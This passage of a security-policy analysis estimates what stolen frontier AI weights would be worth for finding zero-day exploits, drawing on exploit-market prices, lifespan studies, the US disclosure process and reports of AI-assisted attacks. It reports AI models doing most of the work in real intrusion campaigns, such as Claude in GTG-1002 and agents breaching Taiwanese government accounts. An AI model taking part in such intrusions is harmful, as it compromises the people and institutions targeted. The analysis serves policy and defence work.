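A recent theft shows how widely estimates of an exploit's value can differ. Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, the division of the American defence company L3Harris that develops exploits for the US government and its allies. L3Harris built the division partly out of Azimuth, according to Lawfare. Between 2022 and 2025, Williams stole at least eight exploits or exploit components. He sold them to Operation Zero, whose customers include the Russian government, according to CyberScoop.

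Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that Williams signed contracts worth $4 million for the eight tools. Operation Zero paid $1.3 million, according to Local 10's *Senior executive for Florida-based defense contractor sentenced in espionage case* (2026). Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026) reports that Williams admitted causing L3Harris an estimated $35 million in losses. Per tool, Williams was promised $500,000 and received about $160,000, while L3Harris lost an estimated $4.4 million. In February 2026 a federal judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison.

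A seller of stolen exploits has little bargaining power. Williams could not openly invite other bids, and Operation Zero had to consider that Trenchant might discover the theft and get the flaws patched. The $35 million measures the harm to Trenchant's business. Neither figure includes damage to American intelligence operations or to the owners of vulnerable phones and computers. Dataconomy reports that, according to prosecutors, the tools could give access to millions of devices.

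If a spy bribed an employee to copy a model's weights, the size of the bribe would be a poor measure of what the spy's government had gained. In the Trenchant case, Operation Zero bought a senior insider's help for less than Apple now offers for a single exploit, which suggests that the bribe need not be large.

### How long exploits last

An exploit is worth more if it stays secret for longer. Its lifespan ends when the flaw it uses becomes publicly known, often through rediscovery, when somebody else finds the flaw independently. Ablon and Bogart obtained rare data on exploit lifespans from a private group they call BUSBY. Some of its researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products. The data covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, excluding another 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share. Three analysts spent 30 to 45 minutes on each exploit, searching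 public records for signs that outsiders had disclosed the flaw.

Only 127 of the exploits had the dates needed to calculate a lifespan. Outsiders had made 63 of the underlying flaws public by the end of the study. Ablon and Bogart fitted a statistical model in which exploits die at a constant rate, which they estimated at 0.145 a year. The mean life is then one divided by that rate:

mean life = 1 ÷ 0.145 = 6.9 years

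The 95% confidence interval for the mean lifespan runs from 5.4 to 8.8 years. Individual exploits varied much more. A quarter died within about 18 months, while another quarter should last more than nine and a half years. About half had died within five years, so the mean overstates how long a typical exploit lasted.

The study is also known for finding that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stockpile each year. The mean life implies a higher rate, since a death rate of 0.145 means that about 13.5% of exploits die each year. The figures differ because the 5.7% is a median across the years, and the stockpile it describes includes some exploits whose status was uncertain and others that software changes had already disabled in newer versions. The higher rate is more suitable for a buyer who wants to know how long a working exploit will last.

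Even that may be too optimistic for exploits bought on the market. The vulnerabilities BUSBY bought from outsiders lasted 1.4 years on average. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of Exodus Intelligence, put the average shelf life at closer to one year and the maximum at three. One team of sellers told Ablon and Bogart that it preferred its exploits to stop working after 18 months, so that customers would come back for more.

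A software update can also break an exploit while the flaw it uses is still secret. A separate RAND report on the cost of cyber weapons found that phone makers issue minor updates every 20 days on average, compared with every 178 days for industrial control systems. *From Chaos to Capability*, by DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus, draws on an October 2025 meeting of 30 experts and reports that a single Apple update often forces exploit developers across the industry to revise their tools.

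Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found higher rates of rediscovery in *Taking Stock*. They examined 2,679 vulnerability reports, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted the vulnerabilities that a second party had independently reported. The overall rate was 12.7%, with rates of 3.5% for OpenSSL, 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. More than 60% of the repeat reports for Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report.

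These are revised figures. The first version of the paper put the rate at 15% to 20% a year, and Naked Security and others repeated that range. That version had counted some duplicates, where Google's automatic testing system reported the same Chrome flaw twice.

| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they counted | Exploits that one private group had developed, mostly for use | Serious flaws that people had reported to the software's maker |
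| What counts as rediscovery | An outsider makes public a flaw that the group held in secret | A second party reports the flaw before news of it becomes public |
| Software | About 60% closed-source, mainly Microsoft's | Open-source |
| Main weakness | Small, secret dataset that nobody else can check | Many of the flaws may be useless to a spy |

The samples explain much of the difference. People who report flaws to Google or Mozilla often use similar tools on the same code, so they are likely to find the same flaws. BUSBY's researchers were looking for flaws they could exploit, often deep in the code, and may have used different methods. However, Herr and colleagues could count a second report only if it arrived before the flaw became public, so they missed later discoveries. They acknowledge they cannot say how their rates apply to an intelligence agency's holdings.

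Neither study measures the overlap between a state's own secret exploits and a rival's, which is what the state would most like to know. Ablon and Bogart use the overlap between secret exploits and public discoveries as a proxy, but call the assumption behind it weak.

Both studies also describe a time when people did most of the searching. Different teams had different skills and habits, which probably kept the overlap between their findings low. Two governments that ran copies of the same model on the same browser would probably find many of the same flaws, and so would the browser's maker. The overlap would not be complete, because the searches depend partly on luck. If Anthropic had repeated its OpenBSD search, it might have found somewhat different flaws. But a second searcher with a large enough budget would eventually find most of the same flaws.

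Nobody has repeated either study with flaws found by AI, so any new estimate of how long exploits last is a guess. If half of all exploits stopped working each year, the mean lifespan in Ablon and Bogart's model would fall from 6.9 years to less than 18 months. Buyers would pay less for each exploit, but they would need replacements more often, and an AI model could supply them.

### From exploits to a model

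A simple way to value a stolen model is to price the exploits it would produce in a year, leaving out any that its holder could have got from a freely available model:

value per year = (exploits found − exploits a free model would also find) × price − running cost

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model produces 20 exploits a year that governments would want, and that each would sell for $3 million. One team told Ablon and Bogart that a human researcher completed about four exploits a year, so the model would match the output of about five good researchers.

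| Assumption | Exploits counted | Price of each | Value per year, before running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No free model finds any of them, and prices hold | 20 | $3 million | $60 million |
| A glut cuts prices by 80% | 20 | $600,000 | $12 million |
| An open-weight model also finds 15 of the 20 | 5 | $600,000 | $3 million |

Together, the two changes cut the value by 95%, from $60 million to $3 million. Running costs then matter too. If computing cost $100,000 per exploit, the yearly bill of $2 million would be trivial compared with $60 million, but it would take two-thirds of $3 million.

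The example probably exaggerates the damage from a glut. A free model that found 15 of the exploits would push their prices down, but the other five would still be scarce. If they kept their original price of $3 million each, the stolen model would be worth $15 million a year. A glut of ordinary flaws could even leave the price of the best exploits unchanged if the targets that matter most to governments remained hard to break into.

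The number of exploits to leave out depends on who the thief is. XBOW's Chrome exploit shows that a paying customer can already get some valuable work from a public model, so a criminal would gain less from stealing a better one. An intelligence service that did not want OpenAI to see its work would compare the stolen model only with open-weight ones. For that thief, leaving out 15 of the 20 exploits may be far too many, since the open-weight Kimi K3 produced none of the Chrome exploits in July's government tests. If none were left out, the stolen model would be worth $12 million a year even after an 80% fall in prices.

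The price per exploit is just as uncertain. Operation Zero's contracts with Williams averaged $500,000, and at that price the original 20 exploits would bring in $10 million. At Crowdfense's top price for an iPhone chain, they would bring in $140 million, but no broker wants 20 iPhone chains in a year.

For comparison, DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus report that US Cyber Command had a budget of $160.75 million for "cyber weapon payloads" in fiscal 2025 and an estimated $98.6 million for 2026. A model worth $60 million a year would be a major addition to such a programme, but one worth $3 million would hardly be noticeable, and a state would have little reason to risk a diplomatic crisis to steal it. All of these values last only as long as the model outperforms free ones.

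### Why a state might value the model differently

Market prices may overstate what the exploits are worth to a government. Twenty exploits for the same browser are worth much less than 20 times as much as one, because an agency that already has a way in needs only a few spares. Ablon and Bogart make this point about stockpiles, and it applies even more to a model that can produce another exploit when one fails. A large share of real operations also needs no new zero-day, as the experts at the October 2025 meeting pointed out.

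The final product can be surprisingly cheap too. Ellis cites a March 2025 US indictment alleging that the Chinese hacking contractor i-Soon charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email account it broke into. At those rates, a $3 million exploit would have to open between 40 and 300 accounts to pay for itself. Most accounts are not worth using such an exploit on, but a foreign minister's might be worth far more than i-Soon's highest price.

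That difference between targets is one reason market prices may instead understate the value. Ellis argues that a vulnerability has no inherent price and is worth only what a particular buyer expects to gain from it, minus the costs of finding, maintaining and possibly losing it. A government that used one exploit to learn a rival's war plans would gain something whose value no broker's price list could reflect. Governments may also pay less than they would be willing to, because they are such dominant customers that, according to Ablon and Bogart, they could control prices if they coordinated their buying.

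Government spending on keeping exploits usable supports the same conclusion. RAND's report on cyber weapons estimated that maintaining at least five working weapons would cost one military programme between $125 million and $375 million over five years. For exactly five weapons, that is $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year, well above the $3 million in the example. However, a weapon includes more than an exploit, and a stolen model would not remove all the other costs.

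A state that finds its own exploits also avoids depending on sellers. A broker might offer the same exploit to another buyer, and Williams sold Russia tools that were meant for the United States and its allies. Above all, brokers can sell only what somebody has already found, so a government that needs a way into an unusual military or industrial system may be unable to buy one.

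## A model compared with a government's store of exploits

Governments that break into foreign networks keep some exploits in reserve, and a stolen model would serve part of the same purpose. How much it would add depends on how many exploits the leading states already hold, and none of them publishes that number.

### The American stockpile

The most detailed public estimate of the US government's store of zero-days is ten years old. In *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Healey (2016) estimated that the government was keeping dozens and thought the number could hardly exceed 50 or 60. Healey, a scholar at Columbia University, and a class of graduate students based the estimate on interviews, leaked documents and official remarks. It excludes flaws in weapons systems, flaws in foreign products that few Americans or allies use, and exploits for known vulnerabilities.

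Healey first estimated how many zero-days the government kept each year. Until 2014 the NSA largely decided alone which ones to keep. A leaked NSA budget of $25.1 million for buying vulnerabilities suggested between 50 and 250 a year, while a former NSA technical director said it was "very rare" to keep one. Healey settled on dozens a year. In January 2014 the White House took over the decision, and the number apparently fell to single digits. According to press reports, officials reviewed about 100 vulnerabilities in one year and kept about two for offensive use.

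Other outsiders guessed higher. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA hack reveals flaws in White House zero-day process* cites a former NSA operator who spoke of "hundreds", and Benton Institute's *Malware Attacks Used by US Government Retain Potency for Many Years* reports that some experts put the number at about 200.

Much of this disagreement could come from assumptions about how long exploits last. Healey assumed that half of all unused zero-days would become useless within about 12 months. A few months later, Ablon and Bogart published their estimate that exploits last 6.9 years on average. If agencies had kept 24 zero-days a year for 13 years, then five a year from 2014, and had used none up, about 11 would still have been usable in late 2016 under Healey's assumption, compared with about 105 under the longer estimate.

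The government has since published figures for one year. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from ODNI, which oversees American intelligence agencies, states that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in fiscal 2023 so that vendors could fix them. It had reviewed 29 of them for the first time that year and had withheld the other ten in earlier years. The number it kept remains secret, but the stockpile must have held at least ten flaws when the year began. Disclosing those ten removed more flaws from the stockpile than Healey thought the government was adding each year.

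### EternalBlue and WannaCry

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that almost certainly belonged to the NSA. The first batch contained 15 exploits. Several used zero-days in security products from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet, which many American companies relied on.

In April 2017 the group released EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but many users had not installed it. In May somebody launched WannaCry, ransomware that used EternalBlue to spread without human help. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced English hospitals to cancel appointments. The American and British governments blamed WannaCry on North Korea. In June a second worm, NotPetya, used the same exploit, and both governments blamed Russia's military. *Auditing the Government's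 Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024), a law journal article, uses both attacks to illustrate the risk a government takes when it stockpiles zero-days.

WannaCry is the best precedent for the theft of a model, because a state lost an offensive capability, the EternalBlue exploit, and its rivals used it against hospitals and companies. However, the NSA lost EternalBlue despite government secrecy, and the same agency would presumably help guard model weights if the state protected them.

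The NSA's response to the theft would also work badly for a stolen model. Healey cites press reports that the agency had known for three years that somebody had its tools. It adjusted its sensors to detect anyone using them but did not warn Cisco, and it saw no sign of foreign spies or criminals using the tools. The sensors could look for these exploits because the NSA knew what they looked like, but a thief with a model could write new exploits that the model's owner had never seen.

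### How Washington decides what to keep

The US government created the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) in 2010 to decide whether to disclose a zero-day vulnerability or keep it secret, but agencies outside the NSA hardly took part until 2014. The White House published a revised charter in November 2017. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) links the charter to demands for openness after the Shadow Brokers leak, while The Washington Times (2017) links it to the attacks that followed the leak.

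A vulnerability enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* sets out what happens next:

1. The agency that found the flaw sends a description to the secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends either disclosure or secrecy.
2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies.
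3. Those agencies have five days to say how either choice would affect their work.
4. If they disagree, experts argue the case and the review board votes.
5. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency has seven business days to carry it out.
6. If the board chooses secrecy, it reconsiders every year. It also has one business day to reconsider if the government learns that criminals or foreign states are using the flaw.

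The board can also choose a middle course, such as warning only selected organisations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw. Its members include the CIA, the NSA, Cyber Command and the Justice Department, which use exploits. They also include the departments of Commerce, Energy, the Treasury and Homeland Security, which mainly want systems secured. The National Security Council oversees the process, and no company has a seat on the board.

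In 2014 the White House published nine questions for the board to consider about a software flaw. They include how widely important systems use the software, how much harm an enemy could do with the flaw, and whether the government would notice someone else exploiting it. Others cover how badly agencies need the intelligence, whether they could get it another way, and how likely someone else is to find the flaw. The 2017 charter makes disclosure the default unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft employee, told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to measure such risks because it cannot trace every product that contains its code.

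The exemptions are large. Agencies need not submit a flaw they bought under a non-disclosure agreement or received from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding, though they must report it to the board's chair. Healey describes another way around the process. When the FBI paid for a tool to unlock the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone in 2016, it bought the use of the tool but not an explanation of the flaw. Officials decided they knew too little for a review to be useful.

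The intelligence agencies must send Congress a classified report every year, with an unclassified appendix on how many flaws the government disclosed and how many of those the makers patched. ODNI should have published an appendix for each year since 2018, but the one for 2023 was the first to appear, and it omits the number patched because the agencies do not collect it. The reporting duty is the only part of the VEP that Congress has written into law. A president can change the rest, and Healey told Zero Day that the Trump administration might make secrecy the default.

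### China's two-day rule

The VEP mainly covers flaws that the US government finds or obtains itself, while China's system also collects flaws that companies find. Since September 2021, regulations have required companies doing business in China to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours about vulnerabilities in their products or in products they use. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, gives the same limit.

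According to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), the ministry must share the reports with the police ministry and China's national computer emergency centre. The centre's partners include a contractor for the armed forces and a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The state can therefore learn of a flaw before the product's maker has written a patch. Microsoft thought the rule had probably increased Chinese groups' use of zero-days, although Cary and Del Rosso caution that this judgement drew on less than a year of data.

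The Ministry of State Security has a separate supply of software flaws from 151 cybersecurity companies. Cary and Del Rosso found that these companies employed at least 1,190 vulnerability researchers and handed over at least 1,955 flaws a year, including 141 or more of critical severity. These are flaws, not finished exploits, so the count can't be compared directly with Healey's estimate.

The rule makes no exception for flaws that AI finds. Read literally, it would apply to an American company that sells software in China and learns of a flaw from Mythos Preview. The Chinese state could then receive some of the model's discoveries without stealing the model or paying to use it.

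### Stock and source

Cary and Del Rosso compare vulnerabilities to raspberries, because they go bad quickly. A stockpile is useful only if its owner keeps replacing what spoils. If an agency finds exploits at a steady rate, the number it has working at any time eventually settles at:

live exploits = exploits found per year × mean life in years

An agency that finds ten exploits a year, each lasting 6.9 years on average, would eventually hold a stock of 69. If rivals' models cut the average life to half a year, finding ten a year would maintain a stock of only five, and the agency would have to find 138 a year to keep 69.

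| Mean life | Stock from ten finds a year | Finds needed each year to hold 69 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years, from Ablon and Bogart | 69 | 10 |
| 1.4 years, for exploits that their source had bought | 14 | 49 |
| 1 year | 10 | 69 |
| 6 months, an illustration | 5 | 138 |

Short lives also make planning harder. If exploits stop working at a constant rate, one with a mean life of 6.9 years has a 93% chance of still working six months later, while one with a mean life of half a year has a 37% chance. An agency relying on the shorter-lived exploits for an operation six months away would need several spares for each, or a way to make another at short notice.

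A large state could find 138 exploits a year without a model. At four a year per researcher, the rate one team gave Ablon and Bogart, this would take about 35 researchers, and the companies supplying the Ministry of State Security have more than 30 times that many. But the same models that shortened the exploits' lives would already have searched the software, so the researchers would be looking for what the models had missed, and each might find far fewer than four a year.

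AI already finds flaws faster than this. An August issue of the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that an AI system at Mandiant found more than 100 critical flaws in two days while the company responded to a single incident. That figure doesn't show how many of the flaws would have made good exploits.

A government has less reason to stockpile exploits as models get better at producing them. XBOW needed six days to build its Chrome exploit with a public model. An agency that could count on doing the same for any target would need a reserve only for emergencies and for systems whose software it could not copy and study in advance. It could disclose more of the flaws it held, since it could expect to find replacements. But the short lives of exploits also give an agency a reason to use each one immediately, before somebody patches the flaw. Healey recommended in 2016 that agencies not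 use a flaw until the board had approved keeping it. That proposal matters more if an agency can use a model to find a flaw on Monday and finish an operation by Friday, while other agencies are still preparing their replies.

### When a rival has the same model

The NSA has traditionally been more willing to keep a flaw secret if it considers the flaw too obscure or complex for anyone else to use, a category it calls "NOBUS", short for "nobody but us". Former intelligence officials made a related argument against the VEP. Healey quotes two critics who saw no clear evidence that Russian and Chinese zero-days overlapped with American ones. Without that overlap, disclosing a flaw would disarm only the United States.

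Ablon and Bogart's figures gave this view some support. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that outsiders made less than 1% of the flaws in the pair's data public within 90 days, which suggests that prompt disclosure does fairly little good. But the study counted only rediscoveries that became public. If a rival found a flaw and kept quiet, the first owner would still list its exploit as secret even though the rival had the same one.

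A stolen model would make it much more likely that a thief finds the same flaws a government has kept secret. Suppose the United States had used a model to search a popular firewall and had kept ten of the flaws it found. A thief could run the stolen copy on the same firewall and find perhaps six of the ten without seeing any American exploits. It could then secure its own machines against those six flaws or watch for intruders using them, which would make the American stockpile less useful. It could also attack American firewalls, which would still be vulnerable because the US government had told nobody about the flaws.

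The government could limit the damage by using the model to test its own stockpile. The board has to consider how likely someone else is to discover a flaw, and until recently its members could only guess. Now they could run the best available models on the software many times. If the models found the flaw repeatedly, the board would have strong grounds to disclose it. A flaw the models always missed would be a better candidate for keeping, but only until the next model came out. If a thief took the weights, the government would urgently have to retest its whole stockpile.

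### Does the VEP cover flaws that AI finds?

The VEP's rules are the same whether or not an agency uses a model to find a zero-day, but the number of flaws could become a problem. The process once handled about 100 a year. If an agency's model found 1,000 in a year, the board would have to decide four every working day, and each one is supposed to go to every agency for comment. The board would probably have to judge them in batches or have a model sort them first.

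When a company such as Anthropic finds a flaw in Firefox with its own model, it can tell Mozilla without asking the government, and the VEP does not apply. If it also tells the government, whether the VEP covers the flaw depends on the version of the policy. The 2010 text, the U.S. government's *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (2015), expressly covered flaws that the private sector disclosed to the government. Zero Day's account of the board's work mentions government agencies, contractors and foreign partners, but not companies that report flaws voluntarily.

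The VEP's coverage is less clear when the government has access to unreleased models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, invites developers to let the government use their most capable models before release, under terms that include nondisclosure. If the NSA used that access to find flaws in other companies' software, they would be the government's own discoveries, and the VEP ought to apply. But the VEP exempts flaws bought under a non-disclosure agreement, and an agency might try to stretch that exemption to cover these discoveries. An agency could also follow the FBI's approach and pay a contractor whose AI breaks into a device, without ever learning which flaw the AI used.

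The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, does not mention the VEP. The security company Rapid7's proposals include updating the process and having AI companies disclose their models' capabilities in a standard form. An article excerpted in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes growing tension between the government's offensive and defensive interests and calls for disclosure to become a coordinated national and international effort. Neither proposal has changed the VEP charter.

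### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form a new clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds, in consultation with the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Cyber Director. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The order makes the clearinghouse responsible for coordinating repairs and distributing patches, but it leaves out the details. The June issue of *Policy Pulse* was therefore a little unfair in complaining that the order did not address how machine-found flaws would reach defenders.

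The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened in mid-July. It receives reports of flaws through a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Gold Eagle checks that the flaws are real, removes duplicates, and has engineers from government and industry decide which to fix first. It also searches for flaws itself, using models including Mythos, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) explains that Gold Eagle supplements existing disclosure programmes. Companies that share information with it rely on a 2015 law for legal protection. That law was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and a White House official told reporters that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without it.

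Experts were sceptical a month after the launch. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in and wanted it to restore CISA's staff and partnerships instead. Moussouris thought Gold Eagle could be valuable if it sent maintainers only confirmed flaws, without duplicates, but said the Carnegie Mellon team had too few analysts and the Treasury lacked the necessary relationships with researchers. Reports could wait weeks or months for review. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Moussouris also warned that a central collection of unpatched flaws would be "a juicy target for adversaries".

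Gold Eagle exists to get flaws fixed, but until the patches are released, its collection of flaws is much like a stockpile. The NSA, which advises on the program, also breaks into foreign networks, and the order doesn't specify whether it may use a reported flaw before the software's maker has patched it, or ask for the patch to be delayed. China's rule requires companies to report flaws regardless of what they think the state will do with the information. An American company that suspected the NSA of holding back even a few flaws could report to the software's maker instead. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, expects most people to report there first anyway.

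## Who gains more, criminals or states

Criminals as well as governments might want a stolen model, and it may help criminals more. In that case, the victims will be companies and hospitals in many countries, possibly including the thief's own, and no state will gain much on another. An asset is strategic if its theft shifts power between states, as it would if rival intelligence services gained most from a stolen model.

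### The case that criminals and weaker states gain most

A model that can find zero-days would give a new capability to a gang that could never hire people with that skill, while an intelligence service that already employs such people would gain more of a capability it has. Just Security makes this point about Mythos Preview, whose abilities could put high-end hacking within reach of many more governments and criminal groups.

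In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated how much AI would help three groups of attackers over the next two years. It gave its top rating, "significant uplift", only to novices, for phishing and other ways of tricking people out of their passwords. For malware and exploits, it expected a moderate gain for novices and a minimal one for a middle group of organised criminals, mid-ranking states and companies that sell to states. It saw a realistic possibility that the most capable states would gain more than this middle group, and thought they might own enough malware to train a model on.

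It also noted that novices were starting "from a low base", and research on criminal forums suggests that many have stayed there. Computer Weekly quotes the researcher Collier, who found that most forum members discussing AI lacked the basic skills to use it effectively for cybercrime. They used coding tools for hobby projects and for administrative work much like that of any small start-up. Ordinary models will help with that work, so a stolen one with its refusals removed would add little.

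A few lone attackers do much better, such as those in Addis Ababa and Mexico who broke into companies and government bodies using rented models. Lawfare adds that the Addis Ababa attacker could now automate just as much of the work with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model. These cases are good evidence that AI helps weak attackers and that they don't need a stolen frontier model.

### The case that major powers gain most

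Skilled people are scarce even in the best services. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, call this the "human ceiling". Analysts can prepare only so many targets, operators can write only so many exploits and run so many campaigns at once, and a team needs time to replace the tools it uses up. Bahrami and colleagues think such limits help explain why Russia's cyberattacks did so little lasting damage in the first weeks of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. But their subject is war, and they accept that hacking already works well for espionage. Two of them work for Dreadnode, where one builds offensive AI agents, so they are not neutral about what such agents can do.

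How far a model could raise the ceiling depends on how much of the work it takes over. If staff time is the only limit, then:

increase in operations = 1 ÷ (1 − share of all work the model does)

Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in the GTG-1002 campaign. At that level of automation, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations if their service did only tactical work. But people also have to choose targets and interpret what comes back. Suppose these tasks take half of the staff's time. A model that did 90 percent of the tactical work would then do only 45 percent of the total, and the service could run about 1.8 times as many operations.

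*Dark models* (Lee 2026) cites a field report that is closer to the lower figure. The Taiwanese security company TeamT5 saw state-affiliated Chinese groups more than double their attacks after delegating scouting and malware development to DeepSeek and other open models. More attacks do not necessarily produce more useful intelligence. Still, doubling a large service's output could matter more than a much bigger proportional gain by a small gang. A service that went from 500 operations a year to 1,000 would add 500, while a gang that went from five to 50 would add only 45.

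Major powers are also probably better placed than criminal gangs to steal the weights, run them and keep them secret. A company at SL3 on RAND's scale could probably keep out gangs but not leading intelligence services. A major power can also afford the computing power to run many copies, and it has good reason to keep the theft secret, because its targets would improve their defences if they knew. A gang would be more tempted to sell what it had. In 2024 the NCSC was almost certain that capable criminal groups would sell AI tools to anyone willing to pay.

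In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), the NCSC predicted that only highly capable states would be able to make full use of AI in advanced operations, because they had the money, expertise and training data. Most other groups would adapt commercial and open models. The assessment also called fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027, a forecast that now looks too cautious. Lee describes a July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government that the Israeli company Dream called nearly autonomous. Up to eight AI agents worked for four days, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The attackers had built their system from two open-source frameworks, so this kind of operation may not be limited to the richest states for long.

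### Four kinds of attacker

The two sides are partly answering different questions. People who expect criminals to gain most usually compare attackers who have AI with attackers who do not. The case for guarding weights depends on a narrower comparison between the stolen model and the best model the attacker could have obtained without stealing.

| Attacker | What it lacks | Models it can already get | Ability to steal and run the weights | Likely use |
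|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal gangs | Time and skilled staff, but seldom zero-days, since old flaws will do | Open-weight models, and paid ones through resellers | Unlikely to get past SL3, but could rent some computing power | Ransom, data theft, selling access to other criminals |
| Weaker states | People who can write exploits | The same models, plus spying tools from private companies | Would probably need an insider or an ally, but could buy some chips | Spying on neighbours and dissidents |
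| Major cyber powers | Staff time, and perhaps exploits for the best-defended targets | Open-weight models and, in some countries, strong domestic ones | Best placed to do both, although export limits restrict China's supply of chips | Large-scale espionage, preparing sabotage for wartime |
| Lone attackers | Skill and helpers | Open-weight and paid models | Very unlikely, unless somebody leaks a copy | Fraud, data theft, attention |

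Criminals and lone attackers have probably gained more from AI than major powers have, relative to what they could do before. But a major power would probably gain most from stealing a closed frontier model. It has targets that open-weight models cannot reach, it does not want a foreign company watching its work, and it has the staff to use what the model finds. The gain would be smaller for a power whose own companies already make comparable models.

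It is harder to say how much weaker states would gain. They have many of the same goals as major powers, but often depend on spyware companies that can raise prices, refuse to sell or lose access to the exploits their products use. A frontier model could end that dependence. Few weaker states could steal one from a well-guarded developer, so they would gain most if someone else stole the weights and then shared or lost control of them.

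Criminals and state hackers overlap. Lee describes a team of contractors, known to the FBI as QTFY, that operated from 2018 to 2026 for a Chinese company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the armed forces. If a state gave contractors like these a stolen model, some might also use it to make money for themselves.

### What the attacks of autumn 2026 show

On 24 November the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combined freely available attack software with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to paid ones. They exploited no new kinds of weakness. The NCSC thought a typical attacker could already have got everything the software offered, but that it worked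 faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run.

Three weeks earlier, British officials had said that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both statements can be true if most of the autumn's attackers used old flaws, forgotten keys and unprotected services instead of newly found flaws. That fits the view that cheap AI mainly helps people attack badly defended organisations.

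On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI against governments, police forces and critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. It announced no arrests and did not identify the groups responsible (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the warning gave no count of incidents and that people still directed the attacks. Earlier that week, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had reported "numerous" incidents without separating attempts from successful break-ins.

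Much of the FBI's warning concerned ARTEX, a free AI tool for testing an organisation's defences. Attackers adopted it within weeks of its release in July. The FBI had already found that both criminals and state-sponsored groups used it. Microsoft linked it to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, whose agents tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations. The group gained privileged access to several of them within three hours of first targeting them. CrowdStrike, a security company, found that another China-based group had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, and had planted malware at nine of them.

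Nine out of 200 is a success rate of less than 5%, but nine footholds may be enough for a spy if one of them is in a foreign ministry. States are evidently willing to use the same free tools as criminals and can benefit from them. This weakens the claim that only criminals benefit from AI, but it also shows that states do not need stolen weights for much of their work.

None of the autumn's reports divides the attacks by type of attacker, so they cannot show whether criminals or states gained more. The best British breakdown covers only critical infrastructure. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports that the NCSC traced three-quarters of such attacks over the previous year to hostile states. The figures predate the autumn surge and do not show how many of the attackers used AI.

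### Why covert use by states would not show up

A state that uses AI quietly is unlikely to appear in any of these reports. The NCSC described the attack software as noisy and easy to detect, so defenders disproportionately notice attackers who can tolerate being detected. Investigators also know what ARTEX looks like because anyone could download it, but they would have no copy of a tool that an intelligence service had built for itself.

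The choice of model also affects what outsiders can learn. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 by monitoring its own service, but outsiders cannot monitor a model that an intelligence agency runs on its own machines. According to Lee, Chinese developers do not publish reports on criminal use of their models. Dream examined the attack on Taiwan in detail and still could not determine which model the attackers had used.

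It is also too early to judge whether criminals or states gain more, because espionage can take months to detect. In Mandiant's cases, espionage intrusions went undetected for a median of 122 days. At that pace, any count that ends in early December 2026 will miss more than half of the espionage intrusions that began that autumn, even if AI-assisted intrusions take no longer to detect.

The NCSC and FBI reports are good evidence of what cheap AI does for attackers who don't mind being noticed, but they are almost no evidence about stolen weights. If a major power had stolen a frontier model in August and used it carefully ever since, both agencies would probably have published much the same warnings. A large rise in the number of zero-days exploited by espionage groups in 2026 would be more informative, though it would not show whether the groups had stolen, built or rented a model.

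### From a state's theft to criminal use

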